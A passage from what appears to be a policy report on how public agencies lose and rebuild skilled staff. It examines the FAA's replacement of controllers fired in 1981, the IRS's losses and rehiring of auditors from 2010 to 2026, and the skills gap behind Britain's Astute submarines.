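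Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats tacit knowledge as one part of a system that also includes equipment, institutions and a shared belief that the work matters. He thinks a state determined to rebuild nuclear weapons could probably do so eventually, whatever it had lost, so irreversibility is a matter of degree. In a "weak" decline, production stops but the rest of the system remains, and restarting can be straightforward. In a "strong" decline, the system is lost too, including the people who had the knowledge.

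Ritchie's main example is the US weapons complex in the 1990s. After the Cold War, senior officials lost interest, nuclear careers in the armed services became less attractive, and the laboratories lost expertise. The government then acted to stop a weak decline from becoming a strong one. This account of partial decline is more useful for public agencies than uninvention, because few of them lose everything at once. An agency that has lost half its auditors but kept its legal powers, career ladder and records is in a much better position than one that has as many auditors left but has closed its audit department.

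### When a public job depends on tacit knowledge

Tax work uses both kinds of knowledge. Checking whether someone has declared the wages an employer reported relies almost entirely on explicit knowledge. A newcomer can follow written steps, and a computer can do most of the checking.

Judging whether a tax return hides income takes experience that a manual can't supply. When a revenue agent audits a restaurant that reports a very small profit, a manual can list warning signs, such as unusually low margins or an owner who spends more than they earn. But the agent can't tell from the manual whether this restaurant is hiding cash sales, losing food to theft or just badly run. An agent who has audited dozens of restaurants has a sense of what is normal for the trade and the neighborhood, and notices when an owner's answer doesn't fit.

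Written rules are not enough here because nobody can list in advance every difference that might matter. The weapons laboratories had the same problem with scratched parts. Most scratches were harmless, but no one could write a specification that identified which ones, so in the late 1980s the factories sent designers at one laboratory 150 to 200 requests a month for each type of weapon, asking them to decide.

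Slow or missing feedback makes a job more dependent on experienced colleagues. An agent who wrongly suspects a restaurant will usually learn of the mistake, but one who misses hidden income may never find out. A beginner working alone could repeat that mistake for years, much as the weapons designers trusted their predictions until a test proved them wrong. Controllers usually get much quicker feedback.

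The taxpayer may also be trying to defeat the audit. Once people know which signs the agency looks for, they can avoid them, so a manual becomes less useful with age. Files from before a ten-year break would describe old ways of hiding money but not new ones. Police detectives, customs officers and benefit fraud investigators face opponents who adapt in the same way.

Large audits also usually involve several offices. The agent has to know what evidence the agency's lawyers will accept, when to call in a specialist, and which disputes are worth pursuing. The procedures cover some of this, and the rest is the kind of shared knowledge Sims describes.

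Closed case files are the best documents a depleted tax agency has, but a file typically records what the agent found, not why the agent looked there. An agency that still has some experienced agents can estimate how much its files leave out. It could give new agents the manual and the original papers from some closed audits, without the findings, and compare their conclusions with those of the experienced agents. If the two groups mostly agree, the agency could rebuild that part of the work largely from documents. Where they disagree, the experienced agents should train successors before leaving.

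## How long did it take to replace the air traffic controllers fired in 1981?

The FAA spent ten and a half years hiring on a large scale to replace the controllers it fired in August 1981, and the workforce took about fourteen years to get close to its old size. Flight numbers recovered much sooner because the controllers who stayed each handled more traffic. This is probably the best-measured case of a government rebuilding a skilled workforce, because the FAA's medical research institute had recorded academy entrants' performance since 1976 and from 1984 also tracked graduates through to certification.

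### How many controllers were lost

The controllers went on strike on August 3, 1981, after years of conflict between the FAA and their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO). Federal law forbids government employees to strike. President Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return and fired those who stayed out.

Sources disagree about how many controllers went on strike and how many were fired. Broach gives 10,438 strikers and about 10,400 dismissals. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Air Traffic Control System*, based on a review in the weeks after the strike began, puts the walkout at about 11,400 of 17,272 people. Airways' *The PATCO Is Decertified* gives 11,345 dismissals. On the first evening of the strike, the union said 85 percent of its members were out and the FAA said it was closer to 70 percent, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Air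 Traffic Controllers Strike*.

The sources were probably counting different groups. The 10,438 were union members, while the NTSB counted strikers across the whole controller workforce, and its estimate of that workforce was about 1,000 higher than GAO's. A count of strikers would also include people who went back before the deadline and so were not dismissed. Broach says elsewhere that the FAA replaced about 11,500 controllers, but that may be the number of new controllers, since 11,541 academy graduates from 1981 to 1992 certified at their first facility.

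After the strike, GAO counted only about 3,400 certified controllers, down from 13,205. The FAA had lost about three-quarters of the people who could do the whole job. The usual figure for controllers who remained, 4,669, is higher because it counts "operational" controllers, a term the FAA also applied to trainees who had qualified on at least two positions.

The share of controllers lost varied by facility. The radar room that guides aircraft around New York lost 105 of its 124 certified controllers, GAO's Herbert McLure told Congress in *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (1986). New York's en route center lost 243 of 344, slightly less than the national share.

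### How the service kept running

The FAA first reduced the number of flights. At the end of the first week, it ordered the 22 largest airports to halve their scheduled flights for at least a month, Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* reported. In the weeks after the strike, the system could handle 75 to 83 percent of the pre-strike schedule of airline flights. About 3,000 supervisors directed traffic alongside some 2,000 controllers who had not struck, and the armed forces lent controllers. Some of the remaining staff worked 60-hour weeks, according to Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier*.

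The agency also merged blocks of airspace at the en route centers, reducing their number from 721 to 558. Fewer controllers could then cover the same area, but each had more of it to watch. New assistants took over clerical tasks, such as moving the paper strips that showed each flight's details.

Some facilities were soon handling nearly as much traffic as before. The NTSB (1981) found that by September the Denver tower sometimes handled about 94 percent of its earlier traffic with 60 percent of its earlier staff. In August, the Atlanta center had handled 93 percent of its traffic with about 55 percent of its staff. Most of the nearly 200 controllers and supervisors whom investigators interviewed said fatigue was not yet a serious problem. Teamwork and a sense of achievement had raised their morale, but they didn't expect the high morale to last.

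With supervisors working as controllers, nobody was left to do the supervising. Investigators watched one supervisor working a busy position ask for help and wait four minutes for another controller to become free. When the NTSB reported on the system again in 1983, supervisors were still directing traffic nearly full-time. By then, national traffic had returned to about its July 1981 level, but the workforce was about half its former size.

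### Finding and screening recruits

The FAA could begin training at once because it had a waiting list. It told 144 applicants who had already qualified to report to the academy immediately. One of them had been waiting two years, according to Johnson in *The 1981 Sooners*.

The FAA then had to recruit from the general public. Most controllers had previously come from the military or had known someone in the job, and those sources could not supply enough people. The strike had also hurt the job's reputation. One early recruiting notice showed an airliner taking off, but the picture was printed in red ink, and some readers thought the plane looked to be in trouble.

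Applicants took a new aptitude test, which included spotting aircraft on a simplified radar display that would come too close to each other. The government gave the test more than 400,000 times between 1981 and 1992, but to fewer people than that, because some took it more than once. The FAA picked 25,277 applicants for the academy, or about six for every hundred tests.

Screening applicants with the test cost about $20 each, compared with $10,000 for initial training at the academy. The test predicted academy results reasonably well but poorly predicted who would eventually certify. In three of the four groups that Broach analyzed, the test score added nothing to the academy result as a predictor of certification.

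The academy course was a second screen. In the early 1970s, about 41 percent of trainees dropped out at their facilities, typically two or three years into the job. In 1976 the FAA introduced a pass-or-fail course at the academy, and the dropout rate at facilities fell to 8 percent. Most of the people who would have failed at a facility now failed at the academy within months, before they had taken up much of an experienced controller's time.

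After the strike, the FAA planned to triple the number of controllers it trained, which was then 1,800 a year. Over the next four years, an average of about 3,300 people a year entered its academy, and many failed, especially on the en route track.

| Track | Entered academy, August 1981 to September 1985 | Graduated | Certified at first facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route | 8,536 | 4,463 (52%) | 2,758 (32%) |
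| Terminal | 4,997 | 3,390 (68%) | 2,538 (51%) |
| Both | 13,533 | 7,853 (58%) | 5,296 (39%) |

The percentages are shares of everyone who entered, calculated by combining several of Broach's counts. They slightly understate the final yield, because some trainees who left a center or a busy terminal later certified at an easier facility. Even so, the FAA lost many more recruits in training than the 35 percent it had expected. It told GAO that fewer recruits had aviation experience than before the strike.

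Younger trainees were also more likely to certify. Among academy graduates sent to the centers from 1981 to 1992, 81 percent of those aged 22 or younger certified, compared with 53 percent of those aged 31 or older. The FAA already refused most applicants who had turned 31, so it could do little to raise the certification rate by hiring younger people.

### Too many trainees at once

In 1982, 3,416 trainees arrived at the facilities, up from 701 in 1980. Before the strike, the FAA had about 19 certified controllers for each new trainee. In 1982, there were about as many new trainees as certified controllers who had stayed.

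Trainees had to compete for simulators and instructors. GAO found that some were learning from other trainees. One controller who had been certified for eight months was already teaching a second student, and told GAO that someone with so little experience had "no business" teaching.

Certification rates were lowest for the classes that arrived during the rush. At the en route centers, 63 to 66 percent of trainees from the academy classes of 1982–84 certified, compared with 70 to 75 percent from the classes of 1985–88 and 80 to 83 percent from those of 1989–91. Rates at the terminals also rose, from 76–82 percent for the earliest classes to 89–92 percent for the latest.

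Crowding probably explains part of this. Carol Manning, who wrote the chapter on field training in Broach, thinks later trainees got more of their instructors' attention. But she warns that too much else changed at the same time to say why the rates rose. The academy introduced a new screening course in late 1985. The FAA also began choosing trainees' type of facility only after seeing how they performed. In 1981, the NTSB had criticized the old practice of assigning them first. Some centers cut back on training in controlling traffic without radar, which many of their controllers didn't need to do and which had caused a large share of the failures.

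The timing suggests that crowding mattered more for the first part of the rise than for the second. Arrivals had already halved by 1983. The early intake took several more years to get through training, but rates were still improving for classes that began at the end of the decade. Facilities may also have given trainees more time before failing them. Among center trainees who failed, those from the 1981–85 academy course did so after an average of 1.2 years, and those from the later course after about 1.75 years.

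Trainees who succeeded took about three years on average to certify at a center, which is less than recent recruits have needed. They took about two and a half years at the busiest terminals and just over one year at the smallest. Before the strike, controllers had taken four to five years to qualify, partly because they had to spend a minimum time in each civil service grade. The government waived that rule, and GAO said controllers could then qualify in about half the time, so earlier trainees had evidently spent some of those years just waiting.

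Rebuilding was much slower at some facilities than at others. By September 1985 the New York center had replaced only 57 of the 243 controllers it had lost. Its managers estimated that 59 percent of the academy graduates sent there had dropped out. When the FAA invited certified controllers to transfer to seven short-staffed centers, about 500 volunteered, but only 30 were interested in New York. The four airport towers in the New York area had nearly as many controllers as before the strike.

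### When was the workforce rebuilt?

In the government's first forecast, in August 1981, Transportation Secretary Drew Lewis said that air traffic might have to stay below its pre-strike level for as long as 21 months, according to Time. He thought the system might have been overstaffed by up to 3,000 people, and the government expected to hire and train 7,500 new controllers.

| Milestone | Date | Time after the firings |
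|---|---|---|
| Latest date Lewis gave for the end of reduced traffic | May 1983 | 1 year 9 months |
| FAA lifts the last special limits on traffic | December 1983 | 2 years 4 months |
| Yearly flight operations pass their 1981 total | Fiscal 1984 | About 3 years |
| FAA meets its new, lower goal of 12,500 controllers | September 1985 | About 4 years |
| FAA stops hiring from the general public | February 1992 | 10 years 6 months |
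| About 14,400 controllers at work | Mid-1995 | About 14 years |

Lewis's estimate for the traffic limits was off by only seven months, but the staffing estimate was much too low. The FAA had expected to need 7,500 new controllers and eventually certified about 4,000 more than that, partly because traffic kept growing. By 1988, traffic was about 20 percent above its 1981 level. Some of the recruits also replaced people who left during the rebuilding.

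According to GAO figures, the number of certified controllers grew by about 1,200 a year, from 3,400 after the strike to 9,528 in 1986. Over the next two years it grew by only 330 in total, although the FAA had more than 4,000 trainees.

GAO did not explain the slowdown, but retirements and promotions may have contributed. In GAO's 1985 survey, 84 percent of the controllers who could retire within two years said they would. The FAA was planning on 14 percent, based on past experience. Supervisors had similar plans, and certified controllers would be promoted to replace them. Unhappiness with FAA management was the second most common reason for wanting to retire, after worry about changes to federal pensions. Poor management had also helped cause the strike, and the FAA still had not fixed it as it trained replacements.

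The number of certified controllers probably did not return to its pre-strike level until the first half of the 1990s. The FAA hired only about 100 people a year after 1992, so by 1995 most of its 14,400 controllers would have had time to certify. Full proficiency therefore probably took a decade or more to recover, while traffic recovered in less than three years.

### Was the system safe in the meantime?

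The early evidence on safety was reassuring. The NTSB concluded in 1981 that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedure in order to keep flights moving. *Impact of Air Traffic Controllers' Strike on the Safety of National Airspace* compared the errors that controllers reported between January 1980 and July 1982 and found fewer per flight after the strike than before.

But the NTSB's 1983 review casts doubt on any comparison of reported errors. Investigators checked stored radar data and found several cases in which aircraft had flown closer together than the rules allowed and nobody had reported it. The FAA relied mostly on controllers to report their own errors or their colleagues', and a report was likely to lead to punishment. Controllers had also failed to report errors before the strike, but supervisors had been free to watch them then. The NTSB accepted that the system had operated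 safely, since few accidents had involved air traffic control, but it thought the margin of safety was smaller than it should be.

GAO's 1986 review found that the workforce was under strain, with overtime up from 377,000 hours in fiscal 1980 to 908,000 in fiscal 1985. The FAA wanted 75 percent of the controllers at each facility to be certified, but none of the 20 centers met that goal, and their average was 53 percent. The agency's reports to Congress had made the shortfall hard to see. In April 1985 it testified that the centers had 82 percent of the "operational" controllers they needed, but that figure included many trainees.

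Most of the people GAO surveyed rated the system's overall safety as adequate or better, but controllers and managers disagreed about workload. Seventy percent of radar controllers said they had to handle too much traffic at peak times, while facility managers thought only 4 percent did. In January 1982, when traffic limits were in force, the Flight Safety Foundation had judged the system as safe as before the strike, but it now concluded that the system was less safe.

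GAO recommended new limits on traffic until the FAA met its goals for certified staff and overtime. More than a year later, the NTSB called for limits at some of the busiest airports (GAO, *NTSB Recommendations*, 1987). The NTSB's call came nearly six years after the strike and more than three years after the FAA had lifted its restrictions.

GAO repeated its survey in 1988 and found little change. Eighty-five percent of controllers reported a shortage of certified colleagues, down from 91 percent in 1985. About 80 percent had worked overtime in the year before the survey, but the most common complaint about overtime was that the FAA allowed too little of it to cover training and leave. Most certified controllers thought trainees were poorly prepared to handle emergencies, bad weather and holding patterns or to use backup systems.

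The FAA's acting administrator responded that near collisions had fallen from 840 in 1986 to 712 in 1988, and controller errors from 1,202 to 1,042, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). Traffic grew over those two years, so errors per flight fell by about a fifth, provided that controllers reported the same share of errors as before. These figures don't contradict the survey, because a service can make fewer mistakes and still have too few people to cope with an unusually difficult day.

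Flight delays were also common for years while the new controllers learned the job, according to AviationPros' *Control Tower Rift Widens FAA Faces Showdown With Controllers*. An agency short of staff can protect safety by delaying flights, so accident figures alone would understate the effects of the firings.

### The retirement wave

Hiring so many young people at once meant that many of them would retire at about the same time. By April 1996, about 88 percent of controllers had joined since the strike, and the average age of the workforce was 37.

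The FAA made the bunching worse by almost stopping hiring once the rebuilding was over. Between 1992 and 1997 it hired only about 100 controllers a year, not counting any fired strikers it allowed back. This was reasonable in the short term, because few people were leaving and it had enough staff. But it meant few controllers would be in mid-career when the strike replacements began to retire.

The agency predicted a wave of retirements but expected it later than it came. Broach's model assumed that controllers would leave at 56, which put the heaviest losses between 2015 and 2017. But retirements among those hired in the early 1980s peaked in 2007, so many of them must have left well before 56.

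The retirements also left fewer controllers to train more newcomers, a milder form of the 1982 problem. The FAA could have avoided some of this by hiring a few hundred people a year through the 1990s, but it would have had to pay staff it did not yet need.

The wave is probably not the main cause of today's shortage, which Flying's *Report Shows Continuing Lag in ATC Hiring* traces to later problems with hiring, training and transfers.

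## What has the US tax agency's loss of auditors shown?

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost about a third of its auditors, known as revenue agents, between 2010 and 2018. It began rebuilding in 2022 with an unusually large grant, then lost a third of its revenue agents again in the year from January 2025. The agency took more than a year to turn the new money into staff, and those staff needed longer still to finish audits. The losses have also been harder to see than the loss of air traffic controllers in 1981, which airlines noticed within days, because hardly anyone notices when an audit doesn't happen.

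### The slow loss

The IRS's funding fell by about 20 percent after inflation between 2010 and 2018. Labor makes up about 70 percent of the budget, so the agency froze hiring and left posts empty as people retired or resigned. The Congressional Budget Office's *Trends in the Internal Revenue Service's Funding and Enforcement* reports that the number of employees fell by 22 percent over the period, the number of revenue agents by 35 percent, and the number of revenue officers, who handle the hardest debt collection cases, by 48 percent.

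The share of individual tax returns that the IRS audited fell by 46 percent, to about 0.6 percent, and the share of corporate returns fell by 37 percent. Individual audit rates fell mainly for high earners and hardly changed for low earners. Nearly all audits of low earners concerned one tax credit for low-paid workers. An agency short of specialists can keep up its simpler audits, so a count of all audits understates how much skill it has lost.

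### Money first, auditors later

In August 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act gave the IRS nearly $80 billion to spend over about a decade, including $45.6 billion for enforcement. The Treasury Secretary wanted the enforcement money to go toward auditing large corporations, the very wealthy and complex partnerships. At the time, the IRS could start only about 7,500 such audits a year, from more than 4 million returns.

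Hiring was slow at first but sped up in fiscal 2024. CBO's *How Changes in Funding for the IRS Affect Revenues* (February 2024) says the IRS hired fewer revenue agents through 2023 than planned, which suggested that auditors were harder to find than expected. The act paid for the equivalent of 495 full-time enforcement staff in fiscal 2023 and 8,047 the year after, according to the IRS's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. In fiscal 2024 the agency hired 4,048 revenue agents and revenue officers, according to the accounting firm EisnerAmper. Its examination (audit) and collection staff grew from 20,098 to 27,217 in a year, so at least a quarter of them were new to those departments.

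The Washington Times (2023), citing the tax inspector general (TIGTA), reported that the IRS was also pulling experienced revenue agents off audits to train new ones. Those were the agents it most needed for complex returns.

The IRS was also short of suitable courses. Congress ordered a new training strategy in 2019, and in response the agency planned a central school, IRS University. TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Leverage the Most Effective Training for Revenue Agents* (2023) found that in May 2023 the school still had no final structure and no course materials for revenue agents. Its list of the skills an agent needs consisted mostly of general ones, such as decision-making and written communication. New hires took the older courses, which did not cover high-income audits.

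In fiscal 2024, the year of the hiring surge, audits of individuals with incomes above $400,000 rose from about 35,000 to 58,000, but the IRS started only 2,285 audits of partnerships, down from 6,709 the year before. According to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), TIGTA blamed the longer decline in partnership audits on a reorganization, staff moves and training delays, and later on the 2025 cuts. The cuts cannot explain the two-thirds drop in 2024 because they came after it.

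### One recruit's first three years

In 2021 CBO estimated how long a new auditor takes to bring in money. It assumed a recruit who already had experience in the private sector and an audit of medium complexity, which takes 24 months. The first revenue would arrive 30 months after hiring, leaving about six months for training. For someone who joined at the start of fiscal 2024, the timeline looks like this:

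| Date | Time since hiring | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 0 | Joins the IRS |
| April 2024 | 6 months | Finishes initial training and opens a first audit |
| October 2025 | 2 years | Becomes fully productive |
| April 2026 | 2 years 6 months | Closes the audit, and the first revenue arrives |

In a separate part of its model, CBO assumes that new enforcement staff are fully productive from their third year, when each extra dollar spent on them eventually brings in about $6.40. Spending on new staff earns roughly 25 percent of that in the first year and 75 percent in the second. A dollar spent on this recruit in the first year would therefore bring in about $1.60, and a dollar spent in the second about $4.80, though the money would arrive later.

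Many real cases would take longer, because a taxpayer who appeals can delay payment well beyond the end of the audit, and a recruit without experience needs more training. There seems to be no official figure for how long revenue agents take to become proficient at complex cases. CBO's three years is the nearest substitute, but it describes the average return on enforcement spending, not how long anyone takes to learn to audit a large partnership alone.

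The timeline suggests that recruits hired in 2024 had little chance to repay the cost of their training. In April 2025 the Treasury offered IRS staff deferred resignation, with pay until September. The recruit in the example would have been one year into a two-year audit. If that recruit had accepted, a colleague would have had to take over the case or close it early. CBO expects similar disruption to cases when enforcement money runs out, and assumes that the IRS would then collect only about half of what its unfinished cases would otherwise have brought in.

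Revenue from audits rose by 41 percent in fiscal 2024. Most of the increase probably came from audits that existing staff had opened earlier, along with some simpler cases that closed quickly. Even an experienced auditor hired on the day the act passed would not have brought in money from a medium-complexity case until February 2025.

### The sudden loss

Between January 2025 and January 2026, 31,273 employees left the IRS or agreed to leave, about 30 percent of its workforce. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026) shows that the agency lost about 33 percent of its revenue agents. The hiring freeze of the 2010s took eight years to cause similar losses.

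Departures were heaviest among the youngest and oldest employees. The IRS lost 43 percent of its employees under 25 and 40 percent of those aged 55 or older. Almost 40 percent of those who left had more than 11 years of experience, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Took Big Hits as Experienced Workers Accepted DOGE Deals* (2026). In early 2025 the agency also sent termination notices to 7,315 probationary employees. About 4,400 of them had resigned or accepted an offer to leave by the time it reinstated the rest. These figures cover the whole agency, so the pattern among revenue agents may differ. If it was similar, the IRS lost many potential trainers and many of the people they would have trained.

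The agency also tried to cut its training staff. In the fall of 2025 it sent termination notices to 274 employees of IRS University, but court orders cancelled the notices.

By the end of fiscal 2025, examination and collection staff had fallen to 19,612. On January 10, 2026, there were 17,517, about 13 percent fewer than before the hiring surge.

### What happened to audits and revenue

TIGTA published its first full account of the effects on enforcement in August 2026. The table shows the main results, as Taxgirl reports them. The totals for taxes paid in 2023 and 2024 are calculated from the growth rates.

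| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination and collection staff, end of year | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Audits started, individuals with income above $400,000 | 35,000 | 58,000 | 43,000 |
| Audits started, partnerships | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Revenue from collecting known debts | $69.8 billion | $82.1 billion | $81.8 billion |
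| All federal taxes paid | $4.7 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $5.3 trillion |

The number of individual audits the IRS started fell by 30 percent in fiscal 2025, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. Taxgirl gives the same percentage, but its separate counts for higher and lower incomes imply a fall of about 21 percent. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* includes the Taxpayer Advocate Service's count of more than 120,000 fewer audits, which fits the 30 percent figure better.

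Some of the fall in audits came from a management decision. Officials in the division that audits small businesses and the self-employed told the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) that it stopped opening audits from March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year because they didn't know what resources they would have. An agency can therefore lose output before all the departing staff have left, because managers cannot plan.

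As in the 2010s, simpler work held up better. The extra tax that auditors proposed after field audits, which are usually done in person, fell from $24.1 billion in fiscal 2023 to $19.1 billion in fiscal 2025. The amount from mail audits, which are simpler, rose in fiscal 2025 from $6 billion to $7.7 billion.

Revenue from IRS audits fell by 35 percent, or $3.5 billion, in fiscal 2025. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* links the drop to the loss of staff, but the link is uncertain because many of the audits that would have brought in money that year began before the cuts. Departures probably disrupted some of those audits, and a few very large cases can also change the total from year to year. The cuts explain the fall in new audits much more clearly, but most of the money from those audits would have come later. The Treasury Inspector General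 for Tax Administration expects the effects of the cuts "to become more apparent over time."

### Why the damage can stay hidden

Taxpayers paid a record amount in fiscal 2025, 4.2 percent more than the year before. Most people pay what they owe without an audit, so receipts rise when incomes do. Audits brought in about an eighth of one percent of the total. If the IRS had done no audits and taxpayers had behaved the same way, receipts would still have set a record.

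Even total enforcement revenue is a poor measure of auditors' work, because 87 percent of it came from collecting debts the IRS already knew about. The agency had paused many of its automatic letters to debtors during the pandemic and restarted them in February 2024. Its automated collection unit then brought in $14.1 billion in fiscal 2025, up from $12.7 billion the year before, although its staff had shrunk from 4,828 to 2,857. These figures may overstate any gain in productivity. TIGTA warned that the letters probably account for part of the increase in revenue, and that the staff count dates from the end of the year, after many people who had worked on the debts had left.

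Finding hidden income is a different job, and it accounts for most of the missing money. The IRS projects that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time for tax year 2022, including $539 billion from returns that reported too little tax. The agency bases its estimate of underreported tax partly on completed audits, so it is published years later. Fewer audits could also make the estimate less reliable at the time it would be most useful.

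CBO cites research showing that audited individuals voluntarily pay more tax for about ten years afterward than similar people whom the IRS did not audit. CBO estimates that the increase after a field audit averages about 20 percent of what the audit collected. An agency that skips an audit also loses these later payments, and the loss does not appear in its accounts.

### Were the cuts justified?

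Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, argues that nobody ever showed the agency needed the 100,000 employees it had under President Biden. He told Congress in March 2026 that about 75,000 was the right number and that better technology had made the agency more efficient, according to Government Executive's *After shedding 25,000 employees* (2026). He acknowledged that he had no staffing analysis to support the new number. In its budget request, the IRS says that better data and AI will help auditors focus on the returns most likely to be wrong.

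The IRS would presumably drop its least productive work first, so a small cut should cost little, and estimates from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) give this some support. CBO calculated in 2024 that cancelling $5 billion of the IRS's Inflation Reduction Act money would reduce tax revenue by $5.2 billion, so the government would nearly break even. But cancelling $35 billion would reduce revenue by $89 billion, and by early 2026 Congress had cancelled almost $42 billion of the $45.6 billion for enforcement. These estimates don't apply exactly to the actual cuts, because CBO assumed that the IRS would keep up its spending at first and make the cuts around 2030. They still suggest that cuts this large cost the government much more than they save.

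Bisignano also told senators in April 2026 that enforcement revenue was up 12 percent that year and that the five largest cases had brought in about $2 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts* (2026). These results are compatible with a serious loss of auditors, because large cases usually take years and the agency probably opened these before the cuts, when it had more auditors.

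In its own documents, the agency is less confident than its chief. According to Government Executive's *The IRS wants to shrink its workforce by nearly 4,000* (2026), the IRS said in its budget request that it could not sustain performance with fewer staff "without modernization." Danny Werfel, who ran the IRS under Biden, responded that the agency should publish a plan showing how and when technology would make up for the lost staff. NOTUS obtained an internal memo showing that the IRS had requested and received special authority to hire 8,000 people quickly because staff shortages put the 2026 filing season at risk.

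The IRS has hired mostly for jobs other than auditing. Between September 2025 and January 2026, it filled 2,287 posts in taxpayer services, nearly all of them answering telephones, and 590 of these went to existing employees. It also invited some departed staff to return. In June 2026 it was looking for entry-level customer service staff and technicians to process returns (Hood, 2026, *IRS starts looking for staff nationwide*). By October it had made more than 4,000 hires in the year, but its headcount had barely changed (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*).

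The budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the examination and collection positions that Congress funds directly from 23,548 to 19,397, a further drop of 18 percent. The IRS plans to spend $1 billion of the fees it charges on enforcement, which could pay for some of those positions.

*IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that in the fall of 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration called the IRS's headcount "consistent with historical staffing," but said the cuts had happened quickly and removed many experienced employees. If the IRS hired an experienced accountant in January 2027 to audit complex partnerships, the Congressional Budget Office's timeline would put the first revenue in July 2029 at the earliest. It would probably come later, because such audits take longer than the medium-complexity case the office assumed.

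## How long did nuclear skills take to recover after building stopped?

After a long pause in submarine work, Britain took more than thirteen years to get from a signed contract to a new nuclear-powered submarine. HMS Astute joined the Royal Navy in August 2010, nearly five years late, and in early 2026 two of the seven submarines in its class had still not left the shipyard. The pause explains only part of the delay. The government had also agreed to an unrealistic price, hired a company that had never designed a submarine, and underestimated how much of the design would be new.

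Most of the people who lost these skills were not public employees. The Ministry of Defence's engineers and the naval officers who inspected the work were, and so are the staff of the Submarine Delivery Agency, which the ministry set up in 2018 to run its submarine programs. But the designers, welders and fitters work for a private company, BAE Systems, at Barrow-in-Furness in northwest England. They are still relevant to a report on public workforces because Barrow is the only yard that builds British nuclear submarines and the government is its only customer for them. Few other employers need their most specialized skills, so those skills last only as long as the government keeps ordering submarines. The government also paid most of the extra cost when the Astute program went wrong.

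### How long was the gap?

The Astute submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, followed the Vanguard class, which carries Britain's nuclear missiles. The gap between the two classes was longer for some types of work than for others. Most of the dates below come from *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study the ministry commissioned from RAND, an American research institute.

| Work | Vanguard class | Astute class | Gap |
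|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a new class | Original design | Contract signed March 1997 | Almost 20 years |
| Laying a keel | February 1993 (last boat) | January 2001 (first boat) | 8 years |
| Bringing any boat into service | November 1999 (last boat) | August 2010 (first boat) | 11 years |
| Bringing the first of a class into service | 1993 | August 2010 | 17 years |

The yard went without a nuclear submarine for only 14 months, between finishing the last Vanguard boat and laying Astute's keel. But the people who form the hull finish years before the people who test the reactor and weapons, so many trades had a much longer break.

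The first boats of earlier submarine classes entered service eight to ten years apart, according to RAND's *Sustaining Design and Production Resources* (2005), so designers could move straight from one class to the next. The gap before the Astute class was longer, partly because the government changed its plans when the Cold War ended. It dropped the ambitious design it had wanted in the 1980s to counter the Soviet navy and started again with a cheaper one, which added about a decade.

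### What the yard and the ministry lost

Employment at Barrow fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Most of those who left were craftsmen, but many designers and engineers also retired or changed careers. The yard took on a naval tanker and some amphibious ships, which kept part of the workforce employed. But these ships were much simpler than a submarine, and when the Astute contract arrived, the three projects competed for the same designers.

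Much of the lost knowledge was tacit. Drawings for earlier submarines contained little detail, so craftsmen relied on experience to decide how to build what the drawings showed. RAND found that by the time construction of Astute began, the yard no longer had a thorough knowledge of how to build a submarine efficiently or check its quality. The yard had also not updated its methods. Workers still fitted pipes in lengths of no more than two meters, the most one person could carry down into the hull, which meant many welds. American yards had learned to fit out large sections before joining them.

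The ministry lost its skills through deliberate cuts. Up to the Vanguard class, it drew up the initial submarine designs itself, with hundreds of its own and the navy's engineers, and supplied the reactor and most of the equipment. About 50 of its staff at Barrow checked that the yard built what the contract specified. In the 1990s the government decided that industry could do most of this more cheaply. It abolished the inspection organizations, and the corps that trained the navy's ship designers stopped recruiting. The ministry's team at Barrow fell to two naval officers and two civilians.

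Officials had assumed that skilled staff would follow the work into the private sector, but many had already retired or moved to other careers, so neither the ministry nor industry had them. The ministry called its new approach "eyes on, hands off," but it had four people at the yard and no reliable schedule to check progress against, so it could not monitor much of the work. No one established until August 2002 that the program was more than three years late.

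The ministry had planned to reuse many parts from older submarines, but most of that equipment was no longer available because the suppliers had left the business when orders stopped. Finding and approving new suppliers caused further delay.

### Software and American help

The ministry expected three-dimensional design software to save a lot of labor. For earlier submarines, hundreds of draftsmen had drawn the plans in two dimensions. The yard had also built wooden mock-ups to see where the pipes would run and whether people could reach the equipment, but Astute's designers did without mock-ups.

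The software raised costs instead of lowering them. Barrow had used such tools only for its surface ships, and a submarine packs far more equipment into much less space. The software needed extensive changes to handle this, and few British designers had experience using it. The yard nevertheless started building before most drawings were complete, to keep to the schedule, and later had to rip out and redo some of the work.

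The new drawings also showed exactly how to build each section. The yard had lost its experienced builders, and the remaining craftsmen were used to working things out for themselves, so the detailed instructions confused them at first. The designers had to adapt the drawings to suit them.

In 2003 the ministry bought help from Electric Boat, a Connecticut yard that designs and builds American nuclear submarines. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on Astute, roughly a dozen of them at Barrow and the rest over a secure data link. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught Barrow's workers to fit out hull sections upright, which the Americans had found easier than the traditional horizontal method. They also helped write the master schedule the program had lacked. An Electric Boat employee eventually became director of the Astute project at BAE Systems.

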